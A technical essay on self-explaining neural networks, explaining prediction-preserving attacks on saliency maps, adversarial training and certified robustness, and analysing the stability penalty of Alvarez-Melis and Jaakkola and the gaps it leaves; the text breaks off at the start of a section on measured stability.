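# Self-explaining neural networks and training for stable explanations

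## Why explanations change when predictions do not

A self-explaining neural network is a classifier that computes its prediction from a small set of concepts and a weight for each concept, and shows both to the user as its explanation. Two researchers at MIT proposed the design in 2018 because the explanations people were computing for ordinary networks changed even when the input barely did. They wanted stability, which means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Other groups have since trained ordinary image classifiers with the same goal. Stability differs from faithfulness, which means that an explanation reflects what the prediction depends on, and a model can have either without the other.

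For example, a small network might take a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit and output ten scores, one for each digit. It predicts the digit with the highest score. Someone gives it an image of a 9, gets the answer "9" and wants to know why.

An attribution gives each of the 784 pixels a score for how much it influenced the prediction. A heat map of these scores over the image is called a saliency map. The simplest method, which *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) calls the vanilla gradient, measures how fast the score for "9" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Integrated gradients refines this by averaging such gradients along a path from a baseline image, such as an all-black one, to the real image. An explanation can also use concepts, which are larger features that a person can recognise, such as a closed loop at the top and a straight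 stroke below it. It lists how strongly each concept is present and how much it counts towards "9".

Gradient maps are post-hoc explanations, which means a separate method produces them from a finished model. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, also produce post-hoc explanations, but they need no access to the inside of the model. They run it on altered copies of the input and estimate from the outputs how much each feature matters. A self-interpretable network produces its prediction and explanation in the same computation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two families by this difference.

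### The two findings

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) introduced the idea of attacking an explanation while leaving the prediction unchanged. They used 512 photographs from the ImageNet benchmark that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, classified correctly. For each photograph they computed three attributions: the simple gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network relative to a reference input. Then they changed each pixel by at most 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

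The researchers first tested random changes as a baseline, adding or subtracting 8 at random from every pixel. For all three methods, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average. Although this overlap is low, the researchers note in an appendix that random noise altered only local pockets of the maps and did not substantially change their overall shape.

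Deliberate changes did alter the shape. The attack took 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the difference between the old map and the new one. One version lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a targeted version concentrated importance in a region the attacker chose. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the targeted attack moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck, but the network's prediction stayed the same. No attack changed a label or significantly changed the network's confidence. Integrated gradients was the most resistant method.

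Explanations by example were just as fragile. Influence functions explain a prediction by identifying the training images that most affected it. Ghorbani and colleagues retrained the last layer of a larger network to tell roses from sunflowers and attacked 200 test images, again changing each pixel value by at most 8. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. For one sunflower, the network became more confident in its correct answer, but the training images ranked as most influential were now pink and red roses.

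This cannot happen to a purely linear classifier, because its gradient is the same everywhere. A deep network's gradient changes direction as the input changes, and curvature measures how quickly. The researchers also compared the directions that most disturb the explanation and the prediction on 1,000 small photographs, and found that the two can be at right angles. A network's explanations may therefore be easy to change even when its labels are not.

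Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, wanted a number for the same weakness. They are the two MIT researchers behind the self-explaining network. Write *E(x)* for the explanation of input *x*. Their local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input that a search can find within a distance ε of *x*:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|E(x)-E(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

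A large value means that some tiny step in the input changes the explanation a lot. No value is right for every purpose, so the researchers used the estimate only to compare methods. The formula does not require the prediction to stay the same. They relied instead on a small step (ε = 0.1) to keep the model's output roughly unchanged.

They tested seven explanation methods. On a toy data set with two features, LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations for a linear classifier and widely varying ones for a two-layer neural network. On handwritten digits, random noise barely changed the predicted probability but changed the explanations considerably, in some cases dramatically. A search for the nearby image that changed the explanation most affected every method, LIME most of all. For ImageNet photographs, the search took too much computation to run on more than a few images. When it altered a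 photograph of a bull mastiff, the network's probability for that breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the two saliency maps look remarkably different.

Overall, they found that methods which query the model from outside are less stable than methods which use its gradients. If anything, the test understated the instability of LIME and SHAP. Because these two are slow to run, they got 40 evaluations per search where the others got 200, and a shorter search is more likely to miss large ratios. However, LIME draws random samples each time it runs, so some of the variation in its explanations may come from this sampling rather than the model.

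The fragility of gradient attributions is no longer in dispute, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (May 2026) treats it as well documented. What it means is less settled. Ghorbani and colleagues insist that the saliency maps are correct. Each map accurately reports the network's sensitivity at its own input, and maps for two similar inputs differ because the network really is that erratic. On this view, the model needs fixing, which is the argument for changing how networks are trained. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say the answer depends on the user. A developer tracing a bug wants to see every influence on the output, including background noise that matters for one image and not for the next. Someone trying to learn about the object in the image needs the influences that persist across similar inputs, so the explanation should perhaps be more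 stable than the model it explains. That extra stability could make the explanation less accurate about the model. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) warns that a very stable attribution map can still point to a misleading region.

### The attack, defined

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, give a compact definition. For a model *f*, an input *x* and a size limit ε, the attacker looks for an altered input *x\** such that

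$$\|x^*-x\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad E(x^*) \text{ differs clearly from } E(x).$$

This is a prediction-preserving attack. The subscript *p* specifies which norm measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to any single pixel, while the ℓ2 norm limits the total change across the image. In the digit example, each pixel changes slightly and the network still outputs "9", but the heat map highlights an empty corner.

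Ordinary adversarial examples predate prediction-preserving attacks. They obey the same size limit but are designed to produce a wrong label, *f(x\*)* ≠ *y*, where *y* is the true class. A person can catch this by comparing the picture with the label. A prediction-preserving attack leaves the picture looking normal and the label correct, so checking the labels does not reveal it.

The definition has no agreed measure for "differs clearly", so results from different experiments are hard to compare. Requiring only an unchanged label is also a weak condition, because the score for "9" may have fallen from near certainty to barely above the score for "4", in which case a change in the explanation would be reasonable. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) therefore compares explanations only between inputs whose scores for the predicted class, before conversion to probabilities, lie within a set distance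 of each other.

### Who would do this, and who gets hurt anyway

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, mention different people who use explanations, including an applicant who wants to know why a model refused a loan, a developer looking for the cause of errors, and an analyst checking whether the model is biased against a social group. Someone with a stake in what these people conclude can deceive any of them. The medical case in Ghorbani and colleagues is the most worrying. If doctors use the highlighted region of a scan to choose where to take a biopsy, an attacker can lead them to the wrong site without changing the model's diagnosis.

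The company that owns the model may also have a motive to manipulate its explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a model to discriminate on real data and still produce innocent-looking explanations under LIME and SHAP. This attack changes the model and leaves the input alone. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists adversarial inputs, model manipulation, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors as the common threats. Training for stable explanations does not protect against a dishonest owner, because the owner does the training.

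Explanations can also change by accident, without an attacker. A clinician may see two scans that look the same and are both classified as malignant, but with different regions highlighted. The clinician then has no way to tell which region deserves attention. Two borrowers with nearly identical finances may receive different reasons for the same refusal. The random-noise results of 2017 and 2018 apply more directly to these cases than the attacks do.

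### How attacks and defences work

Most attackers search with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker chooses a quantity *L* to increase, starts from a random point within the size limit, and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big).$$

Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises *L*, and the projection brings the image back within the limit if the step exceeds it. *L* is the classification error for an ordinary adversarial example and the difference between the two explanations for a prediction-preserving attack. In a prediction-preserving attack, the attacker also penalizes label changes or discards any image whose label has changed.

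This search fails when applied directly to the gradient maps of many networks. These networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. The network's score is therefore piecewise linear, so its gradient map is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. Inside a piece the search has no slope to follow, and a tester would wrongly record the explanations as perfectly stable. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation while they computed the attack, and the resulting images worked against the original network.

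Adversarial training uses the attack as part of the defence. In the version by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, training minimises the worst error that an attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and trains the network on the altered versions. A normally trained digit classifier scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under a simple one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. The adversarially trained one scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack the researchers ran. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under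 attack. These figures all measure the accuracy of labels, and the formula contains no term for the explanation.

Those 89.3% and 45.8% also depend on the attacks that the researchers tried. A certificate does away with that dependence: it is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain one by adding random Gaussian noise to an image many times and returning the class that the network picks most often. If the top class has probability at least *p_A* and every other class at most *p_B*, the label cannot change within the ℓ2 distance

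$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since the probabilities come from sampling, the guarantee holds with a very high probability that the user sets in advance. On ImageNet the method certified the correct label for 49% of images at a distance of 0.5, with 67% accuracy when nobody attacks. A distance of 0.5 is small; a distance of 1.0 would allow a change of 8 brightness steps in 1,000 pixels.

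### Why the attacker has to know the defence

Defences without a proof have a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradients that attacks use, often unintentionally. By repairing or approximating the gradients, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. PixelDefend, for example, cleaned each image with a generative model before classification. Its designers considered an attack through that step impractical and claimed 46% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step as designed but replaced it with a simple approximation when computing gradients, which reduced accuracy to 9%. The adversarial training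 of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on spoiled gradients, and its claimed robustness held up.

The lesson was to test with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected, although almost all of the designers had already run adaptive attacks. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and needed only well-known tools. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences that combined adversarial training with another technique were weaker than adversarial training alone, because a network trained against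 a weak attack does not learn to resist a strong one.

The same problems can arise when defending explanations rather than labels. A penalty on unstable explanations can make gradients less useful to an attacker, just as a cleaning step can, and the person who designs the penalty will usually also test it. The meaning of a claim that training has made explanations stable depends on what stays the same, which could be the pixel scores, their ranking, the concepts, or only the weights on the concepts. It also depends on what the attacker was allowed to change, by how much, and whether the prediction had to keep only its label or its score as well. The strength of the evidence depends on how the claim was tested or proved. Random noise, an attack borrowed from another paper, an attack built for the particular defence, and a mathematical proof provide very different support.

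## The self-explaining neural network and its stability penalty

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried to stabilise the weights that a model gives to its concepts. They started from linear regression, which needs no separate explanation method, and made it more flexible in steps. The added flexibility makes the model harder to interpret, so they added a training penalty meant to limit this effect. A short calculation shows that the penalty limits less than the design needs.

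### From fixed weights to concepts

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i x_i$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why people can interpret such a model. Its features are observed or measured. Each weight shows how much its feature raises or lowers the output. The model adds up the features' contributions, so the effect of one feature does not depend on the value of another. If income has a weight of 2 in a lender's formula, an extra unit of income adds 2 to every applicant's score. However, using the same formula for every input is too crude for most problems that need a neural network.

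They first let the weights depend on the input. The model becomes *f(x)* = θ(x)ᵀx, shorthand for the same sum of products, where a neural network computes the weights θ(x). (In the formula for adversarial training, θ stood for a network's parameters instead.) Each applicant now gets their own linear formula. The researchers concede that without further constraints this model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and "surely no more interpretable".

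Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a later model for tabular data that has the same form. Suppose the true relationship is *y* = *x*₁ + 3*x*₂, so that a good explanation gives the weights 1 and 3. At the point *x*₁ = 2, *x*₂ = 4, the correct output is 14. A network that outputs the weights 7 and 0 also gives 14, and it can match *y* almost everywhere by setting the first weight to (*x*₁ + 3*x*₂)/*x*₁ and the second to 0. Its predictions are perfect, but its explanation wrongly implies that *x*₂ has no effect. More training data would not help, because the predictions contain no error to correct.

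A penalty on large weights does not help either. The original version of this model penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, and Hammer and colleagues argue that this encourages the collapse. In their example, the weights 0 and 3.5 also give 14, and their penalty is smaller than that of the true weights. They also trained the model on synthetic data with known answers. At a point where the true effects were 0.667 and 0.905, it produced weights of −0.005 and 0.009, so the prediction came almost entirely from the offset. Its mean squared error on test data was 0.0115, close to the true model's 0.0100.

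Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted to rule out such solutions by making the weights vary slowly with the input. Near any input *x*₀, the model should act like a linear model with weights θ(*x*₀), even though the weights may be quite different far away. In a review published by the conference (NIPS, 2018), an anonymous reviewer objected that the design just moves the uninterpretable part somewhere else, since a neural network produces θ(*x*). The user can read the weights but cannot see why the network produced them.

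The next change concerns what the weights multiply. People do not recognise a digit pixel by pixel; they see strokes and loops. The researchers therefore replaced the raw input with a concept encoder *h(x)*, which turns the input into *k* numbers that each measure how strongly one concept is present:

$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

In the paper, *h* can add up groups of pixels, apply filters that an expert designed, measure the distance to typical examples, or be learned during training. It can also leave the input as it is, *h(x)* = *x*, which the paper does for tables with a few meaningful columns.

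Finally, they replaced the sum with a more general aggregator *g*, which combines the *k* products into a prediction. The order of the products must not affect the prediction, and one concept must not alter the effect of another. In all the architectures they list, however, *g* is a plain sum.

### The five conditions

A self-explaining model in their sense has the form

$$f(x) = g\big(\theta_1(x)h_1(x), \ldots, \theta_k(x)h_k(x)\big)$$

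and meets five conditions:

- P1: *g* is monotone and completely additively separable. Each product enters through a term of its own and the terms add up, so a user can read one line of the explanation without the others.
- P2: *g* never falls when one of the products rises. A positive product therefore cannot count against the prediction.
- P3: θ is locally difference-bounded by *h*. This is the stability condition, and it says roughly that the weights may change only in proportion to the concepts.
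- P4: each *h_i(x)* is an interpretable representation of the input. Otherwise the weights would refer to something that nobody can name.
- P5: *k* is small, so that a person can take in the whole list.

The explanation of a prediction is the set of pairs (*h_i(x)*, θ_i*(x)*), and so it includes the concept values as well as the weights.

The designer can satisfy P1 and P2 by choosing a suitable *g*, such as a sum or a weighted sum with positive weights. P4 and P5 depend on the application, and no formula checks them. That leaves P3 as the only condition that training has to enforce. In full, it requires that for every input *x*₀ there are a distance δ > 0 and a number *L* such that

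$$\|x - x_0\| < \delta \quad \text{implies} \quad \|\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\| \le L\,\|h(x) - h(x_0)\|$$

This resembles the usual Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function can change relative to its input, except that the right-hand side has the change in the concepts instead of the change in the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first state a global version, with one *L* for all pairs of inputs, but reject it as too restrictive for real data, which tend to lie on irregular shapes. In the local version, both *L* and δ may depend on *x*₀.

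### One prediction and its explanation

Take the image of a 9 again and suppose that the model has three concepts: a closed loop at the top, a straight stroke below it, and an opening at the top of the kind that many people leave when they write a 4. A classifier needs a separate set of weights for each digit, and the user sees the set for the digit that the model predicts. With invented numbers, the explanation for "9" could look like this:

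| Concept | Presence *h_i* | Weight θ_i for "9" | Contribution θ_i*h_i* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop at the top | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Straight stroke below | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Opening at the top | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| Score for "9" | | | 2.7 |

The weights for "4" might be −1.0, 1.5 and 2.5, which gives −0.9 + 1.2 + 0.25 = 0.55. If the other eight digits also score below 2.7, the model predicts "9", mainly because of the loop.

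The opening has the largest weight in absolute terms but the smallest contribution, because it is hardly present. A concept's contribution is the product of its weight and its value, so someone who looked only at the weights would misread the prediction. The review *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, by one of four graduate students who rebuilt the model from scratch, warns that a learned concept can also take a negative value, in which case a positive weight lowers the score.

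### How the network learns its concepts

Experts can sometimes supply the concepts. Doctors who look for tumours in scans already consider how rugged, irregular or elongated the tissue is, so these are natural units for an explanation. Without such knowledge, the model has to learn its concepts along with everything else. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three criteria for these learned concepts. They should preserve the relevant information in the input (fidelity). A few concepts that don't overlap should be enough to describe any one input (diversity). A person should immediately understand what each concept means (grounding).

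They encourage fidelity by training *h* as the encoder of an autoencoder. The encoder compresses the input into a few numbers, and a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the input from them. If *h* discards something important, the rebuilt image $\hat{x} = h_{dec}(h(x))$ is wrong and the loss rises. They encourage diversity through sparsity, which pushes most concept values towards zero for any given input. After training, they ground each concept by showing a small grid of the training examples that activate it most, and the user works out what these have in common. In one of their digit models, a concept that responded mostly to 7s appeared to stand for diagonal strokes, while another concept's grid contained mostly stylised 2s.

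The whole model trains at once on a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_\theta + \xi\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concepts}}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification error. The second is the stability penalty, and λ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy. The third trains the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write it as a function of the image and its reconstruction only, but they call ξ the sparsity strength and set it to 2 × 10⁻⁵. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* resolves this ambiguity by treating the third term as the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity loss. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) still uses the same three terms in training.

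Most of the model's capacity is in the network that computes the weights. For CIFAR-10, the concept encoder has two convolutional layers and the weight network has five. The researchers chose this design so that the model would remain powerful even with trivial concepts. It also gives some support to the reviewer's complaint, because nobody can interpret the larger of the two networks.

The learned concepts have drawn criticism as well. The same reviewer pointed out that an autoencoder would need an error measure that ignores noise and preserves the features people find meaningful, and that building one takes detailed knowledge of those features in advance. Without such a measure, nothing guarantees that the concepts are easier to interpret than the pixels. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* argues that sparsity limits how many concepts are active at a time, but a single concept can still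 mix thickness with roundness. It also argues that showing the examples that activate a concept most is rather arbitrary, since those that activate it least might suggest a different meaning.

To remedy this, the students used a β-VAE, an autoencoder that encourages the concepts to vary independently. It also allows a better display of each concept, because one can change its value, decode the result, and see how the image changes. Some of their concepts still overlapped. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, another student project, uses two such autoencoders, one of which captures handwriting style so that the other can represent what distinguishes the digits. It also requires the concept encoder to be stable for similar inputs of the same class, which is not among the five conditions.

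### The penalty and what it equals

To turn P3 into something a computer can minimise, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine for a moment that the weights are constants. The prediction then depends on the input only through the concepts. Write *z* = *h(x)* for the concept values and *J_h(x)* for the Jacobian of *h*, a table with one row per concept and one column per pixel, whose entries give the rate at which each concept changes with each pixel. By the chain rule,

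$$\nabla_x f = \nabla_z f \cdot J_h(x)$$

In a linear model, the weight on a feature is the rate at which the output changes with that feature. The researchers want the same for concepts, so θ(x) should equal ∇_z *f*. They note that this is hard to enforce directly. One obstacle is that the real model's output also depends on the input through θ(x), which makes the derivative with respect to the concepts alone ill-defined. They therefore substitute θ(x) for ∇_z *f* in the equation and penalise any mismatch:

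$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x)\big\|$$

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* interprets this formula as measuring the gap between the gradient of the actual model and the gradient of the same model with its weights frozen.

The 2018 paper stops at this point, but for a plain sum the gap has a simpler form that follows from the product rule and is not in the paper. Since *f(x)* = θ(x)ᵀ*h(x)*, its gradient has one part that comes from changes in the concepts and another that comes from changes in the weights:

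$$\nabla_x f(x) = \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) + h(x)^\top J_\theta(x)$$

where *J_θ(x)* is the table of rates at which each weight changes with each pixel. The penalty subtracts the part that comes from the concepts. What remains, written as a column, is

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\|J_\theta(x)^\top h(x)\big\|$$

In the example from Hammer and colleagues, *h(x)* = *x*, so the penalty compares the gradient with the weights directly. They describe the square of this mismatch as the ideal regulariser for their own model. At (2, 4) the gradient is (1, 3) and the bad weights are (7, 0), which leaves a difference of (−6, 3). The second formula uses the rates of change of the first weight, (*x*₁ + 3*x*₂)/*x*₁, which are −3 and 1.5 at that point. Multiplying them by *x*₁ = 2 gives (−6, 3) again. The penalty is the length of this vector, about 6.7, while the true weights 1 and 3 have a penalty of zero.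 The penalty therefore excludes the false explanation that an unconstrained model is free to choose.

### What the penalty leaves free

For each pixel, the second formula multiplies the rate of change of every weight by the value of its concept and adds up the results. Opposite changes can cancel, so the formula doesn't measure how much the weights change overall. Suppose a model has one input and two concepts, both with the value 1, and one weight rises at a rate of 3 while the other falls at a rate of 3. The penalty is |3 × 1 − 3 × 1| = 0, although both weights are changing fast.

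The same thing can happen to the image of a 9 if the concept values stay at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 while the first two weights drift from 2.0 and 1.5 to 0.4 and 3.3. The contributions become 0.36, 2.64 and −0.3, and the score is still 2.7, but the largest contribution now comes from the stroke instead of the loop. If the weights move steadily from the old values to the new ones, the penalty is zero throughout, because the loop's contribution falls exactly as fast as the stroke's rises. An attacker trying to alter the explanation while preserving the prediction wants this kind of change.

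A penalty of zero still leaves the weights a lot of freedom to change. With 784 pixels and three concepts, *J_θ(x)* has 2,352 entries, and a penalty of zero imposes only 784 equations on them, one per pixel. A concept with the value zero drops out of these equations, so its weight can change at any speed. The concept then contributes nothing to the score, but the user still sees its weight.

The penalty also acts only locally. Training sums it over the training images, and at each image it is a derivative, so it describes an arbitrarily small step and never compares the weights at two different inputs. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced the idea, they described a stronger condition, that the gradient at every *x* in a neighbourhood of *x*₀ should be close to θ(*x*₀). The penalty makes the comparison only at *x*₀. In a smooth network, some of the effect usually extends to nearby inputs,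 but the loss does not determine how far. The NIPS reviewer raised the same problem with the stability condition, objecting that it confines the interpretable part of the model to a tiny region around the current input, while a user who wants to know why this input produced this output needs to compare it with the rest of the data.

Hammer and colleagues rejected the gradient version for two reasons. A deep network can fluctuate rapidly at very small scales, so its exact gradient often captures local noise. Training on the penalty also requires the derivative of a derivative, which takes a lot of memory and time when a table has many features. Their replacement covers a finite distance. For each training point, they pick a neighbour from the same class and choose random points on the line between them. They then use the training point's weights to predict the output at each random point,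 and penalise the squared difference between this prediction and the full network's.

With this penalty, at the same synthetic point as before, the model gave weights of 0.656 and 0.913, where the true effects were 0.667 and 0.905. Its test error rose only from 0.0115 to 0.0118. Hammer and colleagues say this guarantees faithful explanations, but that claim is too strong because the penalty is applied only at some points sampled during training. Weight changes can still cancel out at any single sampled point, because the penalty there is again a weighted sum of them. This becomes harder with each additional point in a new direction, because the same weights have to predict all the points correctly.

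The most serious gap is that the penalty does not limit how the concepts change. It subtracts θ(x)ᵀ*J_h(x)*, which removes the effect of changes in *h* on the prediction. If a model's weights are constant, its penalty is zero at every input, whatever the encoder does. An invisible change to the image could then move the loop from 0.9 to 0.2 and the opening from 0.1 to 0.8, and the user would get a different explanation while the penalty stayed at zero. P3 does not rule this out either, because it limits how much the weights change relative to the concepts, but not how much the concepts change relative to the input. A more erratic encoder even makes P3 easier to satisfy, since larger changes in *h* permit larger changes in θ. Zheng and colleagues identified the unconstrained encoder as the weak point of these models and based their attacks on it.

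### Does the definition guarantee stability?

Even a perfect penalty would only be as good as the condition it enforces, P3, which is very weak for raw features and very strict for learned concepts.

With *h(x)* = *x*, any weight network with a smooth output satisfies P3. A differentiable function has a finite rate of change at *x*₀, so an *L* slightly above that rate will work if δ is small enough. If the rate were a million, the weights would be useless as an explanation, but P3 would still hold with *L* just above a million. The user therefore learns very little from the existence of an *L*, because its size is what matters and P3 sets no maximum.

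Even weights that jump can pass. To see this, take an ordinary ReLU network and remove its biases, the constants that each unit normally adds to its input. Doubling the input of a ReLU unit doubles its output. Without biases the same is true of the whole network, and *f(cx)* = *c f(x)* for any positive number *c*. Differentiating both sides with respect to *c* and setting *c* = 1 gives

$$f(x) = \nabla f(x)^\top x$$

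Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) state this result as a proposition in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) contains the same formula, written as a sum of input features with weights that depend on the input.

This is the self-explaining form, with *h(x)* = *x* and θ(x) = ∇*f(x)*. The sum satisfies P1 and P2, and P4 and P5 also hold if the input is a table with a few meaningful columns. The stability penalty is the norm of ∇*f(x)* − ∇*f(x)*, which is zero. Because the network is piecewise linear, its gradient is constant within each linear region, so P3 holds with *L* = 0 at every point inside a region. P3 fails only on the borders between regions, which have zero volume.

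Yet the weights jump whenever the input crosses a border. A small network with two positive inputs shows how badly:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 4\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

When *x*₁ is larger than *x*₂, this equals 4*x*₁ − 3*x*₂, and the weights are 4 and −3. When *x*₁ is smaller, the output is *x*₂, and the weights are 0 and 1. Moving from (1.01, 1) to (0.99, 1) lowers the output only slightly, from 1.04 to 1, but changes the explanation completely. In the first explanation, *x*₁ strongly raises the output and *x*₂ lowers it. In the second, *x*₁ has no effect and *x*₂ raises the output. The weights change by about 283 times as much as the input, or about 2,830 times as much if the two points are ten times closer together.

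P3 permits this because δ can differ from point to point. At (1.01, 1), the border is about 0.007 away, so any δ below 0.007 works. Points closer to the border need a smaller δ, which is allowed because the definition sets no minimum. Each point is stable within its own neighbourhood, which need not include any point across the border.

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) states that most feedforward ReLU networks without biases have the scaling property, and in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) removing the biases reduced accuracy only marginally. Keeping the biases changes the argument little. They add a term to the formula that is constant within each linear region, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allow an offset, though they omit it from their equations. If that offset may depend on the input, an ordinary ReLU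 classifier together with its gradient map meets every condition at almost every point, except that an image has too many pixels for P5. Ghorbani and colleagues had found that gradient maps of ordinary classifiers, among other explanations, were easy to disturb.

Two of the same researchers soon worked on the size of the neighbourhood. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) call the derivatives of deep networks "inherently unstable" and compute a radius around an input within which the derivative provably cannot change. For each hidden ReLU unit, they take the value before the ReLU is applied and divide its absolute value by the length of its gradient with respect to the network's input. The radius is the smallest result over all units. In the two-input network at (1.01, 1), the unit that computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ gives 0.01/√2, or about 0.007,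 and the other unit gives 1, so the radius is about 0.007.

Lee and colleagues then trained networks to enlarge this radius around the training points. Maximising the smallest ratio directly is difficult, so they replaced it with a smoother objective similar to that of a support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the distance between its boundary and the data. The method needs the gradient of every hidden unit, which takes a lot of computation for large inputs, so they used a random sample of the calculations to apply it to a deep network for colour photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. They point out that a stable gradient may be large or small, as long as it stays the same throughout the region, so their goal differs from resistance to ordinary adversarial examples.

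A radius of this sort gives the user information that P3 does not. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a gradient explanation that would otherwise reveal little about a model becomes informative once the user knows that the explanation varies only slowly around the input. To know this, the user needs actual values for *L* and δ, but P3 asserts only that some values exist.

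Learned concepts have the opposite problem. An encoder that turns 784 pixels into three concepts leaves at least 781 independent directions in which a very small step does not change the concepts, to a first approximation. The change in *h* on the right-hand side of P3 is then practically zero, so P3 requires the weights to stay nearly constant in these directions too. Close to any input, the weights would therefore have to depend on the pixels only through the three concepts. The architecture does not ensure this, because the weight network has its own layers and takes the raw image as input. The penalty does not ensure it either, because the cancelling weights can change while the concepts stay fixed, which violates P3 for every *L*, and the penalty is still zero.

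The penalty can also be large where P3 holds. A model with one input, *h(x)* = *x* and θ(x) = *x* satisfies P3 everywhere with *L* = 1. Its output is *x*², so at *x* = 3 the slope is 6 while the weight is 3, and the penalty is 3. The penalty is justified, because a user who reads the weight as the effect of a small change in *x* would be wrong by a factor of two. But this mismatch between the weight and the slope is a problem of faithfulness rather than stability. With raw features, a penalty of zero means that the weights equal the gradient, and their stability then depends on the curvature of the model.

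*L* needs careful interpretation because it depends on the units of the concepts. If every concept value is multiplied by ten and every weight is divided by ten, the predictions, contributions and penalty stay the same, but *L* falls by a factor of 100. Although the sparsity term discourages very large concept values, two models that learned their concepts on different scales can have very different values of *L* for equally steady explanations.

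A condition with a fixed radius would at least close the loophole that lets the neighbourhood shrink. In the two-input network, any search that covers a radius of more than 0.007 around (1.01, 1) finds the jump. The finite-distance penalty of Hammer and colleagues can also detect it, because the weights at that point, 4 and −3, predict an output of −1 at (0.5, 1), where the network outputs 1. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did test the self-explaining network with a fixed radius, using their local Lipschitz estimate with the change in the concepts in place of the change in the input.

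## How the stability of self-explaining networks was measured

In the fixed-radius test, the self-explaining network scored far better than every post-hoc method that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared it with. For this network, their local Lipschitz estimate takes the form

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\theta(x)-\theta(x')\|_2}{\|h(x)-h(x')\|_2}$$

The numerator includes only the relevance weights. For the post-hoc methods, the researchers kept the original ratio of change in the attribution to change in the input.

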